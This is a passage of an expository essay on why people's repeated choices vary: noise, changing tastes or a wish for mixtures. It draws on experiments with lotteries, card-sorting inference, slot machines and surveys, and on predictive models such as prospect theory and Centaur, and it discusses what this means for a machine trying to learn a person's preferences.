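To fill the gap, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues gave 103 students in Zurich 37 pairs of lotteries, 30 of them new and mostly of intermediate difficulty. Each pair came up four times, never twice in a row. Students changed their answer at least once in 50% of cases for the old hard pairs, 16% for the new pairs and 1.5% for the old easy ones. The team used 20 other questions to estimate each student's attitude to risk, and from that calculated the difference in value between the lotteries in each pair. Across the 37 pairs, answers were more consistent when this difference was larger (a correlation of 0.71), as the logit formula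 and most other random utility models predict.

The same experiment directly tested whether people vary their answers on purpose. After the repeated questions, the students saw each pair of lotteries again and could choose a mixture at no cost. They picked an urn with four balls, each standing for one of the two lotteries, and a random draw decided which lottery they got. If people vary their answers because they want a mixture, a student who picked an urn with three balls for lottery A should have chosen A about three times out of four in the repeated questions.

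The students asked for a mixture in 945 cases, about a quarter of the total. The table compares these requests with the students' earlier choices, using counts from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues. The fourth column gives the share of matches expected if someone wants the mixture and makes each choice by flipping a mental coin or rolling a mental die.

| Balls for the lottery with the higher average payout | Cases | Earlier choices matched the urn | Expected matches | Earlier choices were all the same |
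|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 136 | 17% | 42% | 44% |
| 2 of 4 | 337 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| 3 of 4 | 472 | 16% | 42% | 72% |

Only 15% of the requests matched, far below the roughly 40% expected from a perfect randomiser. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested whether matches outnumbered mismatches, which is too strict a standard because even a perfect randomiser would fail it. In 61% of the cases where students asked for a mixture, they had earlier chosen the same lottery all four times. Random choices in the requested proportions would produce this only about 25% of the time.

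In about half of the 716 cases where a student's repeated choices had varied, the student turned down the free mixture and took a single lottery. Some students may have changed their minds between the two parts about wanting a mixture. Even so, a wish for mixtures explains at most part of the inconsistency when repeats are far apart.

### How often people pay for a coin flip

In a second experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues gave 225 people online the same pairs of lotteries and the option of letting a free coin flip choose for them. People took the coin flip 4.7% of the time. When a "tax" halved every payout, which brought the lotteries in each pair closer in value, they took it 5.5% of the time, a statistically significant but very small increase.

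A third experiment varied the price of the flip. The 221 participants took it 11.9% of the time when it was free and 4.5% of the time when it cost between 10 and 50 pence. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that people rarely randomise on purpose, especially when it costs money.

The 4.5% is a share of choices, so it can't be compared directly with the 29% in Los Angeles, which is a share of people. In the third experiment, 56 participants (25%) chose a costly flip at least once and 165 never did. Each participant had 21 opportunities, compared with ten in Los Angeles, but the flip was also more expensive. The two results are fairly consistent and suggest that a sizeable minority of people will sometimes pay to randomise, though not often.

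The stated reasons differed more. In the third experiment, the repeats were far apart and unannounced, but 90% of participants noticed them. Of those who noticed, 84% said they had tried to be consistent. Only 31 people said they hadn't, and ten of these mentioned hedging. This suggests that announcing the repeats changes what people try to do. The announcement makes inconsistency an obvious option, and some students may have taken it as a hint about what the experimenter wanted.

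Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that when people switch answers to a question repeated several times in a row, they show a real taste for randomising when the opportunity to do so is obvious. They also suggest that some of this switching could be error, because the brain may sample its values afresh each time, even for a question it has just answered. None of their three experiments repeated a question in a row, so they leave this open.

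A finding from outside the laboratory supports the idea that people vary their answers deliberately. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker studied applicants to German medical schools, who must submit several rankings of universities at once, although only one ranking will count. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, 14% of the applicants ranked the universities inconsistently. Changing moods are unlikely to explain this, because applicants submit the rankings together, and the stakes were much higher than a few dollars.

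### When a small difference is an easy choice

Closeness in value doesn't fully explain why people vary their answers either. One pair in these experiments offered a choice between 103 tokens and 98 tokens, both for certain. The 5-token difference is about the same as in some of the hard pairs, but only 4 of the 103 Zurich students ever varied their answer. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for models that add noise to the value of each option, including the logit. Those models predict frequent errors whenever two options are close in value, but people almost never err when one option is better in every respect. Models in which a person's appetite for risk varies don't have this problem, because 103 tokens are better than 98 at any appetite for risk.

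People may find it easier to compare options that differ by 5 certain tokens than to compare two risky lotteries with a similar difference in average payout. An analyst who applied the logit formula to both kinds of pair would instead conclude that people care far more about the certain tokens than about the difference in average payout.

*Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) goes further and argues that neither difficulty nor closeness in value explains switching. The study repeated the Los Angeles design with 109 students in Rome and different lotteries. When the repeats were far apart, the switching rate was 34% for easy questions and 38% for hard ones. When the repeats came in a row, it was 20% and 27%. The Los Angeles and Zurich experiments had found far less switching on easy questions.

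They attribute the switching to conflict between the lotteries' attributes. Students switched more when one lottery gave a better chance of the top prize but was worse in another way, such as having a higher chance of winning nothing. On this account, people usually choose the sensible lottery but occasionally try for the top prize.

The evidence against difficulty as an explanation is weaker than it looks, because the easy questions in Rome weren't very easy. In one of them, the two lotteries had the same average payout. In the pilot that Manghi and colleagues used to sort the questions by difficulty, 71% of people chose the same answer to that question, compared with 68% for one of the hard ones.

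The paper's evidence for its conclusion that closeness doesn't matter is mixed. In one analysis, the difference in average payout had no effect on switching. Two others, which take account of conflict between attributes, contradict the conclusion because students switched less when the difference was larger. In one of these, each extra unit of difference lowered the odds of switching by about a fifth (prizes ranged from 0 to 30 units).

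The finding about the big prize may also be partly an artefact of how Manghi and colleagues count switches. They count a student as switching when an answer differs from the student's first answer to that question. If most students start with the safer lottery, most switches will be towards the riskier one, whatever the reason for switching. The results for conflict between attributes don't have this flaw, and they fit the near-perfect consistency in the choice between 103 and 98 tokens, where no attributes conflict.

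### Noise in judgments that have a right answer

Lottery questions have no right answer, so an experimenter can't say which of two conflicting choices was the error. In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (2016), Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues avoided this problem with a task in which they could calculate the best answer. Participants saw between 2 and 16 cards, about three a second, each with stripes at some angle. The cards came from one of two decks (or three, in another version), and participants then had to say which one. In the two-deck version, the stripes tended to lean left in one deck and right in the other, with a lot of overlap.

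The best strategy is to work out how strongly each card favours each deck and add up the evidence. A person can fall short of it in three places:

- in seeing the angle of the stripes
- in judging what a card implies and adding it to the total
- in turning the total into an answer

The number of cards helps to separate these sources of error. Noise in seeing and noise in adding up enter once per card, but noise in answering enters only once. With n cards, the variance of the total noise is roughly

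n × (seeing + adding up) + answering

The variance rose almost linearly with the number of cards. If noise in answering were the main problem, the variance would have been about the same for 2 cards as for 16.

To separate errors in seeing the cards from errors in adding up the evidence, Drugowitsch and colleagues sometimes asked participants to classify only the last card. On those trials, participants could reliably detect a tilt of about 2.4 degrees. Poor eyesight could explain their errors over whole sequences only if the smallest tilt they could reliably detect were about 21 degrees. When the team fitted all three sources of variability together, errors in adding up accounted for 89% of the variability in one experiment and 96% in another.

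This still doesn't show whether the errors in adding up were random. A person who always gives too much weight to the latest card will make the same error each time they see the same sequence. To test for this, Drugowitsch and colleagues ran a third experiment in which they showed each sequence twice, far apart, without telling the participants.

Suppose someone departs from the best answer on 20% of sequences, all equally difficult. If the errors are random, the person will depart from it both times on only 4% of sequences. If they all come from a fixed bias, it will be the full 20%. The general rule is that the correlation between the errors on the two showings equals the share of the error variance that comes from bias:

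correlation = bias variance / (bias variance + random variance)

By this method, bias accounted for 33% of the shortfall with two decks and 37% with three. Almost all the rest came from random imprecision in adding up the evidence. In the two-deck version, participants lost about 29% of the information in each card to this imprecision alone.

A major advantage of repeating trials is that researchers can measure the total bias without knowing what the biases are. Drugowitsch and colleagues found that people gave too much weight to recent cards and to patterns close to vertical or horizontal. These biases made up 72% of the total bias with two decks but only 46% with three, so more than half of the learnable structure in the three-deck errors remained unidentified.

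Drugowitsch and colleagues conclude that random imprecision sets a low limit on how well human choices can be predicted. This limit applies to a predictor that sees only the cards in a fast task. A bias that changed between the two showings would also count as random, although the team looked for slow drifts and found none.

The method also can't show whether a consistent choice reflects a person's values. With the cards, a repeated error is a bias because there is a right answer. A choice of cereal has no right answer, so if someone chooses the same one twice, the cause could be a fixed preference or a fixed bias. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two, however often the question is repeated.

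### Noise in learning what things are worth

People usually learn what they like by trying things, so their choices also vary because trying a less familiar option can help them choose better later. Wang and Wilson (2026) studied this in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, using two simulated slot machines. The experimenters dictated the first four plays of each game, and the 65 participants then had either one or six free plays. Participants saw every set of opening plays twice, several minutes apart, without knowing it.

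The retest formula gives the rate at which purely random choices would differ between the two games. The actual choices differed less often, so something in the opening plays influenced people in a way the model missed. Wang and Wilson estimate that this influence accounted for at least 14% of the variability and randomness for up to 86%, although the random part may include causes unrelated to the game, such as a passing mood.

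Both parts grew in about the same proportion when participants had six plays left instead of one. People therefore chose more erratically when it was useful to do so. A value learner would be wrong to treat all variability as error, because some of it helps people find out what they prefer.

When payoffs shift over time, people often pick the option that has paid less so far. In models that allow for noise in learning, most of these choices come from imprecise updating rather than curiosity. After each result, people adjust their estimate by slightly the wrong amount. The size of these errors is related to activity in part of the frontal cortex and to pupil dilation, which suggests that the errors are real and not just a product of the model.

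*Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* (2023) gives another reason to separate noise in learning from variability in choice. In one of its three conditions, participants chose more variably than in the others but learned more precisely. A single noise term, like the one in the logit formula, can't represent both changes.

Noise in learning makes preferences harder to infer because its effects last. A diner who overreacts to one bad meal may avoid the restaurant for months. All the choices in those months share that error, so collecting more of them doesn't average it out.

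Brain imaging suggests that noise also affects the calculation of value when nothing new has happened. Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019), in *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, scanned 33 people while they chose among lotteries. Nobody was fully consistent. Several brain regions were more active the more a choice clashed with the person's other choices, and activity in these regions also rose with the value of the chosen lottery. A visual area did not show this pattern. The link is a correlation, and at least one of the regions also responds to difficult choices, so the conflict could have caused the activity rather than the reverse.

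If the noise does arise in these regions, changes in taste become hard to distinguish from mistakes. Suppose the brain briefly overestimates how good the curry will be, and the person orders it. One could say that their taste changed, because they want the curry at that moment. If they then enjoy it less than they would have enjoyed the soup, one could call the order a mistake. To tell which it was, an observer would have to know how much they enjoyed the meal, and neither the order nor the scan shows that.

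### What a 70/30 split means

A machine might take over ordering canteen lunches for someone who chooses soup on 70% of days and curry on 30%.

If the curries are mistakes, the split reflects a weak preference for soup. The logit formula gives soup a value about 0.85 higher than curry's, so the machine should order soup every day.

If the person's taste changes, the split is an average over moods. The machine can learn from it that soup is the better choice on 70% of days, but not by how much. Curry could be better on average if it is much better on the other days, as the bus was for the commuter who usually cycled. Ordering soup every day would be wrong on 30% of days, so the machine should find out what distinguishes those days, or ask each morning.

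If the person wants variety, they may want exactly this split. Suppose they judge lunches by two standards and go by the worse score. Soup scores 6 by the first standard and 3 by the second, while curry scores 2 and 9, so soup every day is worth 3 and curry every day is worth 2. If the scores of a mixture average out, 70% soup scores 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 by the first standard and 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.8 by the second. No other mixture is worth as much, so the machine should keep ordering curry three days in ten, and the figure of 0.85 means nothing.

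A dated record of lunches can help explain why someone chooses soup 70% of the time and curry the rest. Moods that last for days produce runs of curry. Independent mistakes produce no pattern, and only 27% of ten-lunch stretches will include exactly seven soups. Someone who plans for variety will stay much closer to seven soups in every ten lunches. But someone who chooses at random for variety will leave the same kind of record as someone who makes independent mistakes.

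The machine could also offer the mixture, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues did, but the answer would depend on how it made the offer. With the same 37 pairs of lotteries, students in Zurich asked for some mixture 25% of the time when they could pick an urn, while people online took a free coin flip less than 5% of the time. The participants were different and the urns allowed uneven mixtures, but the students still asked for a half-and-half urn 9% of the time.

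The experiments suggest that when people choose on separate occasions, without expecting the question again, their answers are more likely to vary because they make mistakes or their tastes change than because they want a mixture. The safer course for the machine then depends on why the person wavers. If soup and curry are nearly equal in value to the person, the machine can let them go on choosing. If the options are hard to compare, like the two surgical treatments mentioned earlier, helping the person compare them would do more good than copying their choices or always following the majority.

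## Whether better predictive models find structure in the noise

A model of choice treats whatever it cannot predict as noise. Researchers can test whether some of that noise is predictable by training a more flexible model on the same data. If the flexible model is better at predicting new choices, the simpler model missed some structure. If it does no better, the remaining variation may be random, or it may depend on something nobody recorded, such as how well the person slept. The data may also contain a pattern but too few examples for the flexible model to learn it.

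### Models that agree with people more than people agree with themselves

Some models predict choices suspiciously well. Sifar and Srivastava (2020), in *Limits on Predictability of Risky Choice Behavior*, asked 58 students in Kanpur, India, 60 questions, each a choice between a safer option and a gamble. The students answered 30 questions a week for three weeks. They saw half of the first week's questions again in the second week and the other half in the third.

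Sifar and Srivastava calculated the share of students who took the gamble on each question. Across questions, the shares from the first and repeated answers had a correlation of 0.78 after one week and 0.67 after two. They used Cohen's kappa to compare each student's own answers, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. The median student had a kappa of 0.25.

Models do much better in prediction contests, where teams fit a model to people's choices on some gambles and then predict choices on others. In the contests Sifar and Srivastava examined, the models' predictions correlated at 0.85 to 0.95 with the observed shares. A standard version of prospect theory agreed with individual answers at a kappa of 0.43 in one contest dataset and 0.51 in another. Sifar and Srivastava concluded that the models had probably been tuned, perhaps unintentionally, to the contests'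 test data, a form of overfitting.

But a good model should agree with people more than they agree with themselves, so the students' own consistency is not the limit on how well a model can predict them. Suppose a student picks a favourite 75% of the time on every question, and the favourite is the gamble on half of the questions. The student's two answers to the same question match 62.5% of the time, against 50% for coin flips, so kappa is (0.625 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.25. A model that always names the favourite is right 75% of the time and has a kappa of 0.5. Prospect theory's scores in the contests are therefore about what a nearly perfect model would get with people as noisy as the Kanpur students.

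The group correlations are low partly because each share comes from so few students. Each student saw 15 of the 60 questions again in the second week and another 15 in the third, so each week's repeats supplied about 58 × 15/60, or 14.5, pairs of answers per question. If single answers correlate at r, the averages of n answers correlate at

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r at 0.25 and n at 14.5, this gives 0.83, even if nobody's preferences change between the weeks. It falls to about 0.76 if roughly a third of the students' consistency comes from personal taste, which largely cancels out in a group average. The observed 0.78 is in this range, and the 0.67 is somewhat below it, perhaps because some students changed their minds over two weeks. With 1,000 answers per question, the correlation would be above 0.99, even though each student would be just as inconsistent.

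Sampling error doesn't explain another of Sifar and Srivastava's results. They used prospect theory, with its parameters already fitted to the first contest's data, to predict the share of Kanpur students choosing each option in their first answers to all 60 questions. Because all 58 students contributed to these shares, a perfect model should have reached a correlation above 0.95. Prospect theory reached 0.69, although it had scored 0.85 on the same questions in the contest.

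They read this drop as a sign of overfitting, but the two groups of people more likely differed. Prospect theory had also scored 0.86 on the contest's second set of questions, which nobody had used to fit it, and an overfitted model would have done worse there. The Kanpur students worked online, whenever they liked and without pay, so they may have chosen more carelessly than people playing for money.

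The 0.95 comes from a later contest with a different procedure, which makes it even harder to compare. Its participants answered each question 25 times in one sitting, and after the first five answers they saw what both options had paid. Sifar and Srivastava acknowledge they don't know whether choices are equally variable under those conditions.

### Noise that came from what people had seen

A second experiment in Kanpur gave a clearer example of structure that looked like noise. Its 47 participants received no description of the payoffs. They clicked two buttons to sample each option's outcomes for as long as they liked, then made one choice that counted. When they faced the same problem again a week or two later, kappa was 0.40 and 0.32.

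Since the outcomes were random, a person could see a lucky run from the gamble in one week and an unlucky one in the next. Sifar and Srivastava therefore picked out the cases where the difference in average payoff between the two samples was almost the same both times. In those cases kappa rose to 0.73 and 0.78.

Much of the apparent inconsistency thus came from people responding sensibly to different evidence. A record of only the problem and the final choice would make them look far more erratic than they were. However, the cases with matching samples may also have been easier, which could explain some of the consistency.

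### How the contests guard against overfitting

Organisers can keep the test answers secret to prevent the kind of overfitting that Sifar and Srivastava suspected. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) report in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* that the 2018 contest did this. Teams had 210 problems to work with, and the organisers published the 60 test problems and people's answers only after the deadline. Forty-six teams registered and 20 submitted a model in time.

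The winner combined machine learning with BEAST, a psychological model in which people compare average payoffs and also run quick mental simulations, some of them biased, for example towards the worst outcome. Its score was about 24, meaning that one would have to average about 24 other people's choices on the same problem to predict the next person's choice better than it did. A purely psychological model came second with a score of 23, and the one entry that used no behavioural theory finished 16th with a score of 15.

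Overfitting is a more serious worry for results obtained after the answers were public. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) reported an error of 0.0048 on the 2018 test problems, compared with 0.0057 for the entry that won the contest. The team, which included the contest's winners, had tried about 20,000 settings to choose the design of their network. They warn that published test sets gradually become unofficial training material, and that contest datasets are too small to rank models reliably. When they drew samples of 210 problems from a much larger dataset, BEAST's measured error varied widely from sample to sample.

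Sifar and Srivastava's 2021 follow-up, *Imprecise oracles impose limits to predictability in supervised learning*, calls overfitting only a possible explanation and recommends restricting access to test data, as the 2018 contest had done. It extends the argument to other human judgments. Radiologists looking for pneumonia in chest X-rays, for example, agree with one another at a kappa of about 0.4, while some models reportedly exceed 90% accuracy.

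The warning is reasonable, because a model can't be more trustworthy than the labels that define its right answers. But the paper's formula has the same flaw as the earlier comparison, because it treats the rate at which two annotators disagree as the minimum error for a model. For the 75% student, the formula gives 37.5%, but the true minimum is 25%.

### What ten thousand gambles added

For years, flexible models predicted choices between gambles poorly, which could have suggested that existing theories had captured everything except noise. On the test problems of the 2015 contest, a standard neural network that saw only the payoffs and probabilities had a squared error of 0.074, more than seven times BEAST's 0.0099, but it had only 60 training problems.

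Bourgin and colleagues collected a far larger dataset of about 243,000 judgments on 13,006 problems, with an average of 16 people per problem. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, then used 9,831 problems to find out which assumptions of the classic theories made predictions less accurate. They trained a series of networks, each with fewer built-in assumptions than the last, and tested them on problems held out from training.

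| What the model assumes | Problems where it predicts the majority choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility: people weigh the value of each payoff by its true probability | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory: people also distort the probabilities | 82.3% |
| Nothing about how people combine payoffs and probabilities | 84.8% |

In the first two rows, a network learned the best possible curves for value and probability, so a theorist's choice of formula did not limit the theories' accuracy. The unrestricted network still predicted choices better than both theories, mainly because it could let the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer, which both theories rule out. Peterson and colleagues also tested 21 published theories, some of which allow for such context effects, and none did better than prospect theory.

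The gain looks small partly because the highest possible score is well below 100%. If 55% of a population prefers gamble A and 16 people from it answer once each, there is about a one in four chance that most of the 16 will choose gamble B. Even a perfect model would then be scored as wrong on that problem, because it would predict A.

The networks predicted better than the theories only when trained on more data than earlier datasets contained. So if a flexible model fails to beat a theory on a few hundred problems, that is weak evidence that the variation the theory leaves unexplained is noise.

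Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, analysed over 90,000 strategic decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games. Again, a neural network predicted the decisions better than the leading theories did.

### A million plays on two slot machines

The clearest case of a flexible model reaching a limit comes from the slot-machine game that Wang and Wilson used. Players are told which machine to play for the first four plays, then choose freely once in a short game or six times in a long one. The first free choice is more variable in long games, and psychologists call this extra variability random exploration.

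Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, asked whether it is really random or only looks so to a simple model. They pooled earlier studies into a dataset of 1,392 people, 169,376 games and about 1.27 million plays. Their simple model is a version of the logit formula:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR + αΔI + B) / η))

Here ΔR is the difference in average payout so far. ΔI is +1 if the player knows less about the left machine, −1 if they know less about the right one, and 0 if they have seen both equally often. The model fits three numbers: α for how much the player values new information, B for a habit of favouring one side, and η for noise. The fitted noise was higher in long games.

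If the extra noise in long games were hidden structure, a flexible model should improve predictions most in those games and narrow the gap in accuracy between long and short ones. Luo and colleagues tried seven kinds of neural network, including recurrent networks, which read the plays in order, and transformers, the design behind language models. They scored each model by pseudo-R², the fraction of log-probability loss it removes compared with a rule that ignores the game. The simple model scored 0.217, and the networks, which were also given the player's identity, scored between 0.312 and 0.385. The typical probability assigned to the player's actual choice rose from 58% with the simple model to 65% with the best network.

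Accuracy, the share of first free choices that a model predicts correctly, changed much less:

| Analysis | Simple model, short and long games | Gap | Networks' average, short and long games | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All players pooled | 80.7%, 73.2% | 7.5 | 81.1%, 73.1% | 8.0 |
| Model knows who is playing | 79.9%, 73.7% | 6.1 | 81.9%, 75.9% | 6.0 |
| Each player's first game only | 88.1%, 76.7% | 11.3 | 82.8%, 75.3% | 7.5 |
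| Network also remembers earlier games | – | – | 78.4%, 73.0% | 5.4 |

None of the networks closed the gap, and in the pooled analysis they hardly improved on the three-number model. This suggests that, for a typical player, the simple formula already captured nearly everything in the four dictated plays that helps predict which machine they choose. Including the player's identity raised the networks' accuracy by 0.8 points in short games and 2.8 points in long ones. In both kinds of game, they were then about 2 points more accurate than the simple model fitted to each player separately.

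Pseudo-R² rose much more than accuracy because it depends on how close a model's probabilities are to the right ones, while accuracy depends only on whether the model's top prediction is the right machine. Some of the rise may also reflect a weak baseline. The simple model estimated three numbers for each player from about 50 games of each length, and estimates from so few games can produce overconfident probabilities, which pseudo-R² penalises heavily.

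For first games, the networks predicted long games slightly worse than the simple model did. The gap between short and long games narrowed only because the networks' accuracy dropped more on short games. This is evidence against Luo and colleagues' suggestion that the narrower gap means the networks recovered some structure in the long games. These figures are also imprecise, because about 140 first games were available for testing. The smaller gap in the last row also comes from lower accuracy on short games.

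In long games, choices became more predictable as the end approached, which fits the idea that people explore less when they have less time to use what they learn. Even the last choice was harder to predict than the single choice in a short game. That comparison is uneven, though, because the network relied on its own predictions of the player's earlier free choices instead of the real ones.

The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its text. Luo and colleagues accept that a network can find only structure that is present in the measurements, and that the remaining gap doesn't prove that the choices are irreducibly random. Nobody recorded where the players were looking, whether they fidgeted, or how alert or bored they were. If boredom affects choices more in long games, it would produce the same gap. Luo and colleagues propose adding eye tracking, video and heart rate to find out whether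 such factors explain it.

The study does complement Wang and Wilson's repeated games. Repeating a game holds constant everything within it, known or unknown, but not what happened in the games before it. Luo and colleagues' networks could use information from earlier games, but it did little to explain why long games were unpredictable.

### How a model can exceed the noise ceiling

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) is a much broader attempt to predict human choices. The team further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, their dataset of written transcripts from 160 psychology experiments, with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices. For participants it hadn't seen, Centaur predicted choices better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. One of the two exceptions in their table of results is the slot-machine game, where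 a hand-built learning model predicted choices better.

Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with an estimated noise ceiling in the two experiments where they could calculate one. The first used the large set of gambles that Bourgin and colleagues collected, and the second offered choices between sooner and later payments. Centaur scored well above the ceiling in both experiments.

No model can beat the best possible predictor in the long run, so the ceiling must have been estimated for a predictor with less information. Standard methods of estimating it treat each answer separately, but Centaur bases its predictions on everything the participant has done so far. In the kitchen shared by tea and coffee drinkers, including each person's previous drink in the record would improve predictions as much as including their names.

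Earlier answers are especially revealing in these two experiments. In the gambling data, people choose between the same two gambles several times in a row, so their last choice is a strong clue to the next. In the payment experiment, the computer adjusts each offer after the person's previous answer to find the point where they are indifferent. The sequence of offers therefore indicates how patient the person is.

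When Binz and colleagues made Centaur predict each answer without this context, it reached only about half of the estimated ceiling, roughly level with the specialised models. The comparison with those models wasn't quite even, because they used a single set of fitted numbers for all participants, while Centaur could adapt to each person as it read. On the payment choices, the specialised model typically gave the actual answer a probability of 52%, barely better than a coin flip, and Centaur gave it 65%. Much of that difference may come from adapting to each person, and less from a better theory of patience.

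### What the model uses

Critics have suggested that Centaur finds shortcuts in the sequence of past choices and pays little attention to the task. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this on 27 of the experiments with eight smaller models that they had trained in the same way. They removed parts of the transcripts and measured how much of the models' advantage over random guessing survived:

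retained = (loss from guessing − loss with parts removed) / (loss from guessing − loss with the full transcript)

Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they got with vague phrases like "some points", the figure fell to −12%. With only the history of choices, it was −26%.

The models clearly rely on the content of the task, so the simplest version of the shortcut objection fails. But the negative scores don't measure how much information the choice history contains, since a model with no information could score zero by guessing at random. The models scored below zero because they were tested on transcripts unlike any they had trained on. A model trained on choice histories alone would probably do better.

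Oh and Gobet also found signs of a limit. After training, the eight models differed by only 0.028 in average loss on new participants in familiar experiments, although the largest had 23 times as many parameters as the smallest. They describe the scores as falling in a narrow band, as if near a ceiling, and suggest using such models to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment.

That would be useful, but models can also score similarly because they share a training method and a dataset. Oh and Gobet say that they can't separate these explanations. Their data suggest that the models could still improve. The largest model's loss fell by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 over four successive doublings of the training data. If the gains kept shrinking at that pace, data from more participants would lower the loss by about another 0.03, as much as the whole spread between the models.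 The learning curve hasn't clearly flattened, though extrapolating it is risky, as the coin-flip and language-model examples showed.

Performance showed no sign of a ceiling on experiments unlike those in the training data. The eight models' losses ranged from 0.79 to 1.03, and larger models did better. These experiments came from Psych-201, a successor dataset 3.5 times the size of the first. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), which introduced Psych-201, found that language models match human behaviour less well after the training that turns them into assistants.

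Predicting a person's next move is also easier than behaving like a person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) had Centaur play several experiments with only its own earlier choices as the history. In a card-sorting task whose rule changes without warning, it kept applying old rules much more than people do. In a task where the better option switches partway through, Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than the original Llama model did, but Llama's own choices were more like the learner's. A model predicting a person can correct its course at every step because it always sees the person's real last move, which it doesn't have when it acts alone.

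### Turning a prediction into a theory

A flexible model can show that a theory is missing something without showing what it is. Researchers can find what is missing by looking at the choices that the model predicts well and the theory doesn't.

Binz and colleagues analysed an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts recommended them. Some experts were right more often than others. A language model read the transcripts and suggested that people pick the product with more recommendations and, in a tie, follow the most accurate expert. On a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, where lower is better.

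The largest differences came from cases where people chose the product with fewer recommendations because a better expert had endorsed it. Binz and colleagues replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting recommendations and trusting the best experts, and the score improved to 71.7. The new rule is as accurate as Centaur and fits on one line. Choices that would have looked like slips under the strict rule followed from how people weigh the quantity of advice against its quality.

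### Good predictions with the wrong preference

The gambling data show that predicting people's choices well may reveal little about what they want. Besides their unrestricted network, Peterson and colleagues built a model that switches between two utility functions depending on the gambles. One function treats gains and losses alike, and the other gives losses more weight. This model predicted the majority choice on 84.2% of problems. The unrestricted network did so on 84.8%, but it contains no utility function, and so nothing that a machine could try to maximise on a person's behalf.

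Even that model doesn't settle what the machine should do. Suppose it can accept a bet for someone that wins $110 or loses $100 on a coin flip. If gains and losses count equally, the bet is worth $5 on average and the machine should take it. If losses count double, the bet is worth −$45 and the machine should refuse. The model predicts which function will fit the person's choice in a given situation, but its predictions don't show whether the extra weight on losses is something the person cares about or a mistake they would like help avoiding.

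Sometimes we can tell that a choice is a mistake, though not from the data. When every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, some people still pick the worse one, and Peterson and colleagues' model includes a fixed probability that they will. Including these errors makes the predictions more accurate, but no one would want a machine that chooses for them to make the same errors. The model represents these errors as it does everything else, as a probability of choosing an option.

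*Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critique of Centaur, describes it as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Value learning needs more than an account of cognition, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even to a model that predicts every choice perfectly and explains how the person made it, unless someone also assumes which parts of the explanation are goals.

A good predictor could still help by identifying bets that a person would accept next to one alternative and refuse next to another. The machine could then show the person both cases and ask which answer they stand by. Acting on the reply would mean assuming that people judge their own preferences better when they see the conflict. That is plausible for bets, but the predictor could not have learned it from their choices.

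## Repeated surveys and simulations of individual respondents

Choices between gambles involve little of what people care about. Survey questions on taxes, abortion or trust in the courts address it more directly, but people's answers to these also change when they are asked again. Survey researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether people who give unstable answers have a settled opinion. More recently, researchers have had language models imitate individual respondents and compared the models' accuracy with how consistently people repeat their own answers.

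### Answers without opinions

Researchers at the University of Michigan interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) reported that, on a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when coin flips would have produced 10. Yet national opinion hardly moved, because switches in opposite directions cancelled out. People's 1956 answers also predicted their 1960 answers about as well as they predicted their 1958 answers. If people had really been changing their minds, their answers should have changed more over four years than over two.

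Converse concluded that many people had no opinion on these issues and picked an answer to oblige the interviewer. He called such answers non-attitudes. In the simplest version of his model, some people have a fixed opinion and the rest answer at random. Anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must then have been answering at random, so their 1958 answer should not help predict their 1960 one. Converse found almost exactly this for a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, though the model fitted other questions less well.

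If Converse was right, no amount of data would reveal these people's preferences on the issue, because they have none.

### What a third interview adds

Suppose people's answers in two interviews have a correlation of 0.54. The correlation may be below 1 because of measurement error, real changes in opinion, or both. A third interview helps distinguish them because real change accumulates over time, while error affects each answer separately.

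Let ρ be the reliability of the question, the correlation that two answers would have if nobody changed their mind. Let s₁₂ and s₂₃ be the correlations between people's true opinions in successive interviews. The three observed correlations are then

r₁₂ = ρ · s₁₂, r₂₃ = ρ · s₂₃, r₁₃ = ρ · s₁₂ · s₂₃

and dividing the product of the first two by the third leaves only the reliability:

ρ = r₁₂ · r₂₃ / r₁₃

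| | Interviews 1 and 2 | Interviews 2 and 3 | Interviews 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only error (ρ = 0.54, no change) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Only change (ρ = 1, s = 0.54) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Both (ρ = 0.6, s = 0.9) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

Converse's data looked like the first row. In 1975, Christopher Achen reanalysed the same interviews with a correction of this kind. He concluded that most people's opinions were stable and that vague questions caused most of the instability in their answers.

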